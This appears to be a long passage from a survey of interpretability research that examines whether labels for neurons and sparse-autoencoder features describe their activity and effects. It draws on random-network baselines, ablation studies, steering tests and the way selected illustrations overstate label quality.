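Real layers also apply activation functions, so the argument holds only roughly for them. To test the effect of these functions, Heap and colleagues generated 10,000 points from three sparse quantities and mapped them into two dimensions. When plotted, the points formed arms, because one quantity was usually much larger than the others. After the points passed through a random two-layer network with ReLU, the arms remained and fewer points lay between them.

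This suggests a second explanation, that random layers create sparse structure themselves. The researchers tested it on data built from 512 directions in a 256-dimensional space, with about five active at a time. At the same reconstruction quality, SAEs described these data much more sparsely than they described normally distributed noise. But the difference was small after both the data and the noise had passed through a random network. SAEs also found sparser descriptions of word embeddings after a random network had processed them.

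Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more for the language models. But sparse structure created by the layers cannot produce good labels on its own, because a label has to predict a feature's activity from the text. That requires each token to affect the activations consistently. Tokens do so in a random model, because even a random embedding is the same every time its token occurs, but not in the control.

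### Features that are active on one token

If random models mostly pass on which token is present, their features should each respond to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues measured this with *entropy*. Let $p_t$ be the share of a feature's total activation, over its top-activating examples, that falls on token $t$. The entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

A feature that is active only on "papers" has $p = 1$ for that token, so $H = 0$. If a feature's activation is spread equally over eight tokens, each has a share of 1/8 and $H = 8 \times \tfrac{1}{8} \times 3 = 3$ bits. If one token has 93% of the activation and seven others have 1% each, $H$ is about 0.56 bits, so a few stray activations raise $H$ only slightly.

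In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features respond to meanings that many words can express. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise with depth. Entropy therefore distinguished the trained models from the random ones, while the label scores did not.

However, high entropy alone is not a sign of learning. The control had consistently high entropy because its features were active on many unrelated tokens. Entropy was more informative when compared with label scores in the largest model. In the random versions, features that were active on more tokens tended to have worse labels, but the trained model also had features that were active on many tokens and still had good labels.

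A feature with low entropy isn't necessarily trivial, either. In one SAE, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context, such as mathematical writing. Such a feature has an entropy near zero, like one that is active on every "the", even though it also depends on the surrounding text. Heap and colleagues describe their entropy analysis as preliminary.

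### A one-layer model and a chess model

Bricken and colleagues got mixed results on whether label scores distinguish trained from random one-layer models, though Heap and colleagues cite them as finding that the scores do. Bricken and colleagues made their random model by shuffling the numbers within each weight matrix of the trained one. When Claude predicted activations from the labels, the random model's features had a higher median score than the trained model's.

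Single-token features were again the reason. Bricken and colleagues counted a feature as single-token if the same token had the highest activation in all 20 of its top examples. The random model had more of these features, which were easy to label and predict. Its remaining features scored lower than the trained model's, and about as badly as polysemantic neurons. Many of them were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of computer code or of documents in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

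Two other measures favored the trained model:

- A person who did not know where each unit came from rated the trained model's features as more interpretable.
- Claude used the labels to judge which output words a feature makes more likely. The median accuracy was 74% for the trained model's features and 50%, the same as guessing, for the random model's.

The second result was inevitable, because a random model's output is unrelated to the meaning of the text. Raters also gave points for sensible effects on the output, which made part of the difference in their ratings inevitable too. But the result for the activations agrees with the later study more closely than Heap and colleagues suggest. It also shows that a small trained model does not always do better than an untrained one.

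The difference is clearer in chess. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained SAEs on a language model that had learned from 16 million games, written as lists of moves. The model never sees a board, but a program can work out the position from the moves. This gives a correct answer for 768 properties, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, such as "there is a white knight on f3". For each property, the researchers found the feature that predicts it best, and they averaged the F1 scores of these features:

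$$\mathrm{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \max_{i,\,t} F_1(f_i > t\, f_i^{\max};\, g).$$

Here $G$ is the set of properties, $f_i^{\max}$ is the highest activation of feature $i$, and the threshold $t$ ranges from 0 to 0.9. The second measure was how well the features that indicate a property at least 95% of the time could reconstruct whole positions from held-out games. Heap and colleagues report that SAEs were considerably better at extracting meaningful structure from the trained chess model than from one with random weights.

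Heap and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own results to the data. In language, a concept like "serendipitous" is rare and has its own word, but useful chess concepts need not be rare. The measures also differ, because Karvonen and colleagues fixed the properties in advance, while a labeling model can use any description that fits, including the name of a single token. A feature that is active whenever the text contains "Nf3" could have an accurate label and a high fuzzing score in any model. But it would poorly detect a knight on f3, because the knight may stay there for 20 moves after the text mentions it. Detecting many of Karvonen and colleagues' properties likewise requires keeping track of the game.

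### Are the random models' labels wrong?

The labels from a random model may still be good ones. If a feature in a random model is active on "papers", then "the word papers" is the right label and deserves a high score. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility, noting that a random network still performs a basic kind of computation, which the SAE may describe accurately. They also do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. On this view, a high average score does not prove that the SAE has found complex things the model learned.

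The reply is right about what the score measures, but some labels in the paper's random sample of features describe more than the examples support. In one re-randomized model, a feature's three top examples all had their highest activations on the token "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its label was wrong: it described people or entities that possess something or have authority over it. Another feature's top examples all contained "tasks", and its label described nouns for tasks, responsibilities or jobs. This label fits the examples but suggests that the feature responds to a meaning. Texts containing "chores" or "duties" could show that it does not, but a test with randomly chosen inactive texts would rarely include those words.

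Some of the trained model's labels in the sample were also vague or inflated. One feature in its twelfth layer was active on text such as "JDK" and "path expand user", but its label was a long list of punctuation marks and grammatical elements. The particular risk with a random model is that a label describing a meaning makes a feature that responds to a single token look like something the model must have learned.

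### Other ways to tell them apart

Two studies from 2026 used other tests and found differences between trained and untrained networks. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tested whether SAE features reappear across SAE training runs. In a trained GPT-2, 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, although its SAEs could still get high detection scores. The share may have collapsed because each run settled on different tokens, since GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and the SAEs had only 16,384 features.

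Features within the trained model also varied in stability, and the labels partly reflected this. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy using only the labels. A researcher with only one SAE could treat such wording as a rough sign that a feature is unstable.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in the models' own dimensions, without training an SAE. It counted a feature as found if its score reached 0.75.

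| Model | Average score, trained | Average score, random weights | Features found with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.84 | 0.68 | 11 of 175 |

The random models still scored above 0.5, the level of guessing. The paper attributes this to similarities between token embeddings that survive the random layers. In a separate search without a list of target features, the random models yielded only one candidate in 600 attempts. It was active on unrelated tokens such as "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo". These results don't contradict those of Heap and colleagues, because a method that looks for coherent groups of words would not count a single-word feature as a success.

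*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes using randomized networks in a formal significance test. (The title refers to a brain scan in which a dead salmon seemed to respond to photographs.) Researchers would run the whole labeling procedure on many randomized networks and check how often they score at least as well as the trained one. Suppose a trained network's labels score 0.82 on average, and 19 randomized networks all score lower. If training made no difference, the trained network would rank first of the 20 only 5% of the time.

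Other baselines could help answer narrower questions. The paper's suggestions include randomizing only some blocks of layers or using a network from partway through training. If the labels score just as well halfway through training, for example, the scores give no evidence of anything the network learned in the second half.

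## Does the label say what the unit does?

A unit's incoming weights determine when it is active, and its outgoing weights determine what its activity changes. Most labels describe only the first. In the last hidden layer of a classifier, the difference is easy to write down. The score for class $c$ on image $x$ is

$$s_c(x) = b_c + \sum_k w_{c,k}\, a_k(x),$$

where $a_k(x)$ is the activation of neuron $k$, $w_{c,k}$ is its outgoing weight to the class, and $b_c$ is a constant. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on dogs and 0 on everything else, with a weight of 0.3 to "husky" and −0.5 to "wolf". On every picture of a dog, it raises the score for "husky" by 3 and lowers the score for "wolf" by 5. "Dog" is the right label for its activations, but its main effect is to stop the network from mistaking dogs for wolves. Its activations could never reveal this, because they would be the same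 with any other outgoing weights.

People have some reason to read a unit's label as a description of its effect. In the output layer the label does describe the effect, since a neuron that is active on huskies produces the answer "husky". Training also makes a connection between label and effect likely, because a unit that reliably indicates dogs is useful for recognizing them. But a hidden unit may still have an effect that its label doesn't describe, so researchers have to check.

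### The dispute over selective units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others (*On the importance of single directions for generalization*, 2018). They used a small network for handwritten digits, a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They measured each unit's selectivity with the same index as Gale and colleagues, then set the unit to zero and recorded how much worse the network did.

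In the digit network, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage done by removing it (a rank correlation of 0.095), and removing many of the highly selective units had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing others. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units may harm a network, and that studying networks through such units may be misleading. Many unit labels name features, such as wheels or fur, but Morcos and colleagues pointed out that they had measured selectivity for classes and not for features.

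Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied by measuring accuracy on each class separately. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, the images that most activated one conv5 unit showed beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Overall accuracy averages over all 365 classes, so a loss of 23 points in one class lowers it by only 0.06 points.

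Removing a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the conv5 units, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but removing any one unit lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point. With 365 classes and only 200 test images in each, the worst-hit class will show some drop by chance, so these figures need a baseline. When Zhou and colleagues removed random directions from the same layer, the largest drops were smaller.

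The two groups mostly agree about the data but disagree about what counts as important and whether selective units are worth studying. In the scene network too, removing a more selective unit lowered overall accuracy less, but it lowered accuracy more on the class that unit affected most. The class-by-class results are more relevant to labels, since a "bed" unit wouldn't be expected to help with waterfalls. The ablations don't support the suggestion that selective units are harmful, because a unit that matters less than others doesn't necessarily do harm.

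Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a unit's concepts predict which class is hurt most when the unit is ablated. They trained a simple classifier on three copies of AlexNet, using each conv5 unit's overlap with the concepts from network dissection. On two other copies, it predicted this class correctly for 38.7% of the units, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. So activations carry information about effects. But the classifier used the overlap with all 1,198 concepts and ablation results from other networks, which is much more information than a person gets from the best-matching label alone.

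Two years later, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that ablation shows what happens when a network loses a unit it was trained to have, but not whether it needed to learn such a unit in the first place. In a separate experiment, they had found that networks trained with a penalty on class selectivity did about as well as ordinary ones, and sometimes better. Networks can therefore do without class-selective units, but one that has learned a "bed" unit may still depend on it.

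Leavitt and Morcos also cite a case in which a neuron's well-known label was a poor guide to the effect of removing it. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues found a neuron in a text-prediction network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Researchers later removed this "sentiment neuron" and found that the network could detect sentiment nearly as well without it.

### Removing labeled units

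In 2020, Bau and colleagues removed groups of units from a scene classifier with 512 units in its last convolutional layer. They measured accuracy on a class by how well the network distinguished it from all the others, where guessing would score 50%. They used the training images to rank the units by how much each one mattered for recognizing ski resorts, then used other images to test the effect of removing them.

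| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy across all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing the four most important units for ski resorts, which network dissection had labeled snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered accuracy on that class to 64.0%. Removing each class's 20 most important units lowered accuracy to 53.0% on average across classes. Units that were important for many classes tended to match their labels better.

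This is strong evidence that the network relies mostly on a few units to recognize each class, but weaker evidence that the labels describe what those units do. Bau and colleagues picked the units by their effect and looked at the labels afterwards. The labels for snow and mountains fit a ski resort, but those for houses and trees would fit many other scenes equally well. A stricter test would pick units by their labels and predict which classes the network will recognize less accurately without them.

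In a second experiment, they did pick units by their labels. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns random numbers into realistic pictures. In a GAN trained on photographs of churches, they removed the 20 units that overlapped most with trees. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3% across 10,000 generated pictures, while the buildings stayed the same and the network filled in the walls that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 "door" units added doors to buildings, but almost never to trees or the sky. Leavitt and Morcos, who otherwise criticize labeling single units, praise this line of work on GANs as a good example of a causal test.

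However, a GAN's units are active before the picture exists, so the label "tree" describes what the network generates when the unit is active, not an input the unit responds to. The experiment shows that a label based on a network's output can predict the unit's effect on that output. It doesn't show the same for a classifier or a language model, where researchers usually label a unit by its inputs.

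### Swapping activations in a language model

Huang and colleagues tested labels based on inputs, using the ones GPT-4 had written for GPT-2 XL. If a group of neurons represents years, then giving them the activations they have for a different year should change the model's answer accordingly:

1. Run the prompt "The year after 2000 is" and save the neurons' activations.
2. Run "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neurons' activations with the saved ones.
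3. Check whether the model now answers 2001 instead of 2024.

The tasks involved converting units, comparing numbers, choosing verb tenses and naming capitals, and the model could do all of them without the swap. For each concept, such as numbers or locations, the researchers ranked the neurons in three ways: by GPT-4's labels and scores, at random, and by how well their activations separated the concept's tokens from other tokens in the test. They then swapped between 1% and 100% of the neurons and counted how often the answer changed as predicted.

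Neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels did about as well as randomly chosen ones on most tasks. The exception was numbers, where they did better than random neurons but far worse than neurons chosen by their activations on the test's own tokens. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons ranked by those activations accounted for 80% of the effect.

The last ranking also uses only activations, so its success shows that activations can help find neurons that affect the output, at least when the activations come from the task at hand. GPT-4's labels seem to have lost this information, which is plausible given how poorly even the best of them predicted activity. A label like "numbers" is also too vague to distinguish a neuron that detects a number from one that helps compare two numbers.

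The test is also hard for any single neuron to pass. Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping one neuron changed the answer. A fifth of a layer in GPT-2 XL is 1,280 neurons, and each may contribute a little to the answer. This test would not distinguish a neuron with a small effect in the right direction from one with no effect.

### Labels based on outputs

A more direct way to describe a unit's effect is to look at the words it makes more likely. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compare two methods. *VocabProj* multiplies the unit's output direction $\mathbf{v}$ by the matrix $W_U$ that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token:

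$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\, \mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v}).$$

LayerNorm rescales the direction as the model would. The highest entries of $\mathbf{w}$ correspond to the tokens the unit promotes, and the lowest to those it suppresses. *TokenChange* sets the unit to a high activation on 32 short texts and records which tokens' scores change most. For both methods, a language model turns the token list into a label.

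To test a label against inputs, the researchers checked whether sentences written to fit it activated the unit more than neutral sentences did. To test it against outputs, they generated texts with the model while the unit was at a high activation, and did the same for two random units. Another language model then chose which of the three sets of texts fit the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

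Labels from top-activating examples generally did better on the input test and labels from promoted tokens on the output test, in some cases by 15 to 30 percentage points. Using both kinds of evidence usually worked best on both tests. Even the best labels predicted outputs correctly for only about 66% of SAE features from the residual stream and 45% to 50% of units from the layers that contain the neurons.

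The difference between the two kinds of label can be informative. One feature was active on text about business and competition, but it promoted words related to war. Together these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither label would suggest on its own. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared both labels by hand for 100 SAE features, considering only labels that had passed both tests:

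| Relation between the two labels | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| Output label is more general | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

So even among labels that passed, fewer than half of the input labels could have stood in for the output label.

Output labels can also help find inputs that activate a feature. Some SAE features are called "dead" because no text in the probe dataset activates them. The researchers built new prompts from the tokens such features promote or suppress, and activated 62% of the dead features from the residual stream but only 9% of those from the other layers. But VocabProj works worse in early layers, whose effects pass through many later layers before reaching the output, and neither method can easily describe a feature that tracks something without a word for it, such as a token's position.

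### Labels from the weights

Because weights determine both when a unit is active and what it changes, some researchers try to read labels from them directly. Golimblevskaia and colleagues do this for *transcoders*, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing its activations. Their method, WeightLens, multiplies a feature's input weights by the embedding of every token and picks out the tokens with unusually high values. It adds tokens from the labels of strongly connected features in earlier layers, then keeps only the tokens that activate the feature when the model runs. It can also add the tokens the feature promotes.

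WeightLens needs neither a probe dataset nor a language model to write labels, but it found valid tokens for only 25% of features in a Llama model, 33% in Gemma-2-2B and 59% in GPT-2. The other features mostly depend on context. Its labels matched or beat those from top-activating examples on some tests of activity, but no method's labels predicted effects on the output well. The researchers suspect that many transcoder features do similar things, so changing one has little effect. One feature was active on words like "on" and certain verbs, but mainly helped the model produce phrases such as "based on" and "the basis of".

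Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split a neuron's weights into several directions, each tied to a small set of tokens. Their method, ROTATE, looks for directions close to the original weights that give a few tokens extreme scores and most tokens scores near zero. The researchers then removed one direction $\mathbf{v}$ at a time from the weights $\mathbf{w}$:

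$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{ablated}} = \mathbf{w} - (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{v}.$$

Removing a direction from the input weights cut the neuron's activation to nearly zero on texts that matched that direction and barely changed it on others. This is good evidence that the directions separate the neuron's themes. The output weights were tested by inserting them into a prompt that makes the model put them into words. After a direction was removed, the model produced that direction's tokens 87% to 90% less often, while removing a different direction made them slightly more common. This shows what the weights contain, but not how much the neuron changes the model's answers in normal use.

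Avrahamy and colleagues also combined the directions into a label for the whole neuron. A language model compared these ROTATE labels with labels from a more elaborate method based on activating examples, and preferred the ROTATE labels in 63% to 69% of comparisons on texts ranked 100 to 500 by activation. The model was judging which label better explained the activation, so this result is again about inputs.

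### Do well-labeled features steer better?

To change a model's behavior, people often pick an SAE feature by its label and add its direction to the model's activations, which is called *steering*. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs with better label scores are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs of five types on three language models. They used detection accuracy as the label score. To score steering, they had a language model rate whether the resulting text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

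The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the two scores was 0.30, so in about 65% of pairs of SAEs, the one with better labels also steered better, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. The correlation was strongest for SAEs with about 50 active features per token (0.54) and disappeared for those with 520 or more.

Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. Steering scores were 53% higher than with an earlier selection method, and their correlation with label scores fell to about zero. The features that steer best are therefore easier to find by measuring their effects than by looking for good labels.

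These correlations compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether a well-labeled feature steers better than a poorly labeled one in the same SAE. On that question, Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite Paulo and colleagues' finding that several input-based scores correlated negatively with an intervention-based score. One reason may be that steering uses the feature's decoder direction, which can be random even when the label is good, as in the SAEs with frozen decoders.

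### Using an input label

A label that predicts when a unit is active is enough for finding texts about a topic or noticing when a topic comes up. For editing the model or explaining one of its answers, the label only suggests which effects to test. Leavitt and Morcos describe a possible test for a neuron that responds to curves. If the network relies on the neuron, removing it should reduce accuracy on images with round objects, and the drop should be larger for neurons that are more selective for curves. Removing a direction that represents curves across many neurons would show whether the network relies more on the group than on the single neuron.

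If removing a "curve" neuron changes nothing, the label may still correctly describe when the neuron is active, but it is not evidence that the network needs this neuron to detect curves.

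## How selected illustrations overstate the labels

Most readers first see a labeled unit in a figure, as a row of images with a label above it. A layer can have hundreds of units and an SAE can have millions, so researchers have to choose which ones to show, and they usually choose clear ones. Even an accurate figure can therefore make the units it leaves out seem clearer than they are.

### A figure from network dissection

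One figure in the 2017 network dissection paper compares concept detectors in ResNet, GoogLeNet and VGG, all trained to recognize scenes. According to the caption, the figure shows the two highest-IoU matches in each network and, for each unit, the four Broden images that activate it most.

The four images in the figure show very little of what a unit responds to. Broden has at least 59,250 images, since each color appears in that many on average. A unit's mask covers 0.5% of all positions in the dataset, an area equal to about 300 whole images. Even if the mask filled all four images, they would contain only about 1.4% of it.

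These four are also the images most likely to fit the label. The dog neuron in the earlier example was active on 1,000 photographs. Dogs appeared in 250 of those, but in all of the top 20. Four photographs drawn at random from the 1,000 would include one photograph of a dog on average, and the chance that all four show dogs is about 0.4%.

Some units in the figure respond to mixtures even in their strongest images. Bau and colleagues point out one in GoogLeNet that is active on horses and dogs, and another that is active on jets and white ellipsoids. The figure cannot show how much worse the other units are than the paper's best example, which has an IoU of about 0.30. Freiesleben notes that up to 37 units in ResNet match "airplane". The paper's charts of detectors don't show the differences in IoU either, because a unit counts as a detector whether its IoU is 0.05 or 0.30.

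### The best four of 1,000 units

The network dissection labels that La Rosa and colleagues computed for a ResNet18 give an idea of the whole distribution, with an average IoU of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.03. Suppose 1,000 units have scores with this average and spread. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest one will typically be 3.2 standard deviations above the average:

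$$0.05 + 3.2 \times 0.03 \approx 0.15.$$

A lognormal distribution is more plausible here than a normal one, which would put about 5% of the scores below zero. The lognormal has no negative values and a longer tail of high ones. The table shows typical scores for both. The last column uses the lognormal scores and assumes that the unit's mask and the concept cover equal areas.

| Unit | IoU, normal | IoU, lognormal | Share of mask on the concept |
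|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.15 | 0.26 | 41% |
| Second | 0.14 | 0.22 | 36% |
| Third | 0.13 | 0.20 | 34% |
| Fourth | 0.13 | 0.19 | 32% |
| Median | 0.05 | 0.04 | 8% |

If scores are lognormal, a figure of the best four units would show units that score four to six times the median. The lognormal version also comes closer to the 0.30 in the 2017 paper, but the comparison is rough because the networks and datasets differ.

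The gap between the best score and the average grows with the number of units. The largest sparse autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained has about 12 million features that were active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. If their scores were normally distributed, the best would be more than five standard deviations above the average.

Choosing units by their scores also exaggerates those scores. Researchers measure each score on a limited set of images, so the top units score highly partly because of chance. If chance accounted for half of the variance in the normal example, the best unit's score would fall, on average, from 0.15 to about 0.10 on new images. The real effect is probably small for common concepts and larger for scenes, which have few images each in Broden. Researchers can avoid it by choosing units on half of the images and reporting their scores on the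 other half.

### Intuition without hypotheses

Leavitt and Morcos argue that research on interpreting networks relies too much on unchecked intuitions, and they see such illustrations as part of this problem. A vivid picture can make people feel strongly that they understand a network, whether or not it represents the network faithfully. Researchers who inspect pictures by eye may also pick the ones that fit their expectations, even without meaning to.

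In their view, a picture of what excites a neuron encourages people to assume that the picture represents the neuron's behavior, that the neuron is responsible for a clearly defined part of the task, and that the neuron is representative of the network. Each assumption needs its own evidence. They borrow an example from Huszár of a neuron that responds to random noise, like the static on an old television. A program that computes the neuron's ideal input may produce a plain gray square, which looks nothing like the images that activate the neuron most. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that people can also deliberately make such computed images misleading.

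Leavitt and Morcos support their argument with the history of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that many of the methods they tested produced nearly identical maps after they randomized the network's weights. Many of the maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector. People found the maps convincing because outlines look meaningful, and without a baseline nobody could tell that the maps revealed little about the network.

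Leavitt and Morcos also argue that researchers often don't say what result would prove them wrong. Their first example is the claim that feature-selective neurons are "the foundation" of how networks function, which nobody can test without knowing what "foundation" means. A slightly better claim is that, if selectivity is important, researchers should find selective neurons. This could be false, but finding a few such neurons proves little, because some may occur by chance or exist without the network needing them. A figure of well-labeled units supports only this second kind of claim. The test they propose for curve neurons is stronger because it predicts what removing such a neuron will do.

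They recommend stating hypotheses that could fail, measuring effects instead of judging them by eye, and testing whether an explanation helps people. Researchers who use individual examples should compare them with a baseline or show where the examples fall in the overall distribution. For network dissection, this could mean marking the pictured units on a histogram of all the IoU scores.

Leavitt and Morcos chose their two case studies, saliency maps and single neurons, to illustrate the dangers, so the cases don't show how often illustrations mislead people. They also list the studies of object detectors and curve detectors among those that rely "solely on visualization or qualitative properties". This is unfair to both, since Zhou and colleagues had raters count the images that did not fit, and Olah and colleagues tested their curve detectors on synthetic curves. But the argument for showing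 the distribution doesn't depend on these examples, because the best few picked out of many are better than the typical one.

### What selected examples are good for

The main defense of selected examples is that researchers need them to explore a network and explain their findings. Leavitt and Morcos accept this and call intuition an indispensable first step. Randomly chosen units would be poor illustrations of unit labels, because many have no clear label. A single well-tested example is also enough to show that interpretable units exist. Templeton and colleagues say they present their first four features, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, only to show this.

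In the same study, a striking example led to real tests of another feature. Templeton and colleagues noticed that the feature was active on a Python function with the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt". It could have been detecting typos or something specific to Python. However, it was also active on the same mistake in two other programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It was active on division by zero too, which involves no typo. They settled on the label "errors in code", and then found that strongly activating the feature made the model report an error in a correct program. Several of these tests could have refuted the label. They say they have not shown that the feature covers every kind of error, and they suspect that many other features respond to errors as well.

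Such tests justify confidence in one feature, but they don't show how many of the others would pass.

### How researchers describe their choices

Bricken and colleagues say that the features they examine in detail are "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". For each one, they report how strongly its activity correlates with an automatic test for the kind of text named in its label. The correlations are 0.80 for DNA sequences, 0.74 for Arabic script, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64, a way of writing data as text. They think the base64 figure is low mainly because their test for base64 is too broad. Even so, readers can see from the figures that the chosen features are not all equally convincing.

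One of the researchers also scored a broader set of 162 features and neurons, using examples from the whole activation range and without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not even guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. These figures exclude the 460 of the 4,096 features that were active extremely rarely or never. The researchers also published all the features from 90 dictionaries on a website that can sort them randomly, so readers can draw their own sample.

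Templeton and colleagues took much the same approach in 2024, warning that their four main features are not representative. The example texts come from the 20 inputs that activate each feature most, but readers can click through to a random sample. To compare typical units, they had Claude 3 Opus label 100 random features and 100 random neurons and predict their activations. Its predictions were significantly more accurate for the features on average.

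Even for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the researchers do not report P(active | concept), the share of texts about the bridge that activate it. They say it is hard to measure without bias. As a basic check, they confirmed that the feature is strongly active on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages. Readers therefore know fairly well what a strong activation means, but not how often the feature fails to activate on text about the bridge.

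Researchers can also use a selection rule that leaves them no choice, as Huben and colleagues did when they listed the first five features in one of their dictionaries. In the network dissection paper, Bau and colleagues explain how they chose the units in the figure of best matches, but they describe the units in another figure, three from each layer, only as "a sample".

### Labels that lose their scores

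A careful description of how a unit was chosen doesn't help people who see only the label. The network dissection paper opens with a figure that repeats three labels from earlier studies. In the caption, Bau and colleagues write that one unit "detects table lamps", another bicycle wheels and a third people, but they give no score for any of them. The lamp label came from the study of object detectors, and readers can't tell from the later caption that "detects" is based on the unit's 60 top images.

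Labels also spread outside research papers. Simon Willison's blog post about the study by Templeton and colleagues quotes a sentence that lists features for empathy, "sycophantic praise" and "sarcastic praise". The sentence includes each feature's identification number, so readers can look up the texts that activate it, but it gives no scores.

Public databases make this kind of reuse easy. A Neuronpedia search for a topic returns a list of labels in the same format, and at least some of the pages show no score. But the labels are not equally reliable. Golimblevskaia and colleagues rescored Neuronpedia's labels as a baseline for their own methods, using about 250 transcoder features per layer. They tested whether texts written from a label activated the feature, whether the feature was active mainly on texts that fit the label, and whether it affected the output as the label described. The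 labels did worse on features that depend on context than on features that respond to particular tokens. People who reuse a label can't see this difference unless they test the label again.

Freiesleben warns that some methods already explain a network's decisions to users by assuming its units represent human concepts. If a label is wrong, these users get a wrong explanation and are even less likely than readers of the original paper to find out where the label came from.

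### What should appear beside an illustrated label

Readers can judge a labeled unit much better if the caption states how the researchers chose it and from how many units. The unit's score means little without the layer's median score and a baseline score, such as that of random directions. The caption should also identify the probe dataset, the activation threshold, and the person or program that wrote the label. If the images are the ones that activate the unit most strongly, a row of randomly chosen activating images below them would show how quickly the theme fades.

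For the dog neuron, a few sentences can cover most of this: "We chose this neuron because its label had the highest score in the layer. A person labeled it 'dog' after seeing the 20 images, out of 10,000, that activated it most. Dogs appear in 25% of the 1,000 images that activate it, compared with 6% of all images. The neuron is active on 42% of the images with dogs. When we set its activation to zero, the network still recognized dogs but began to mistake sheep for goats."
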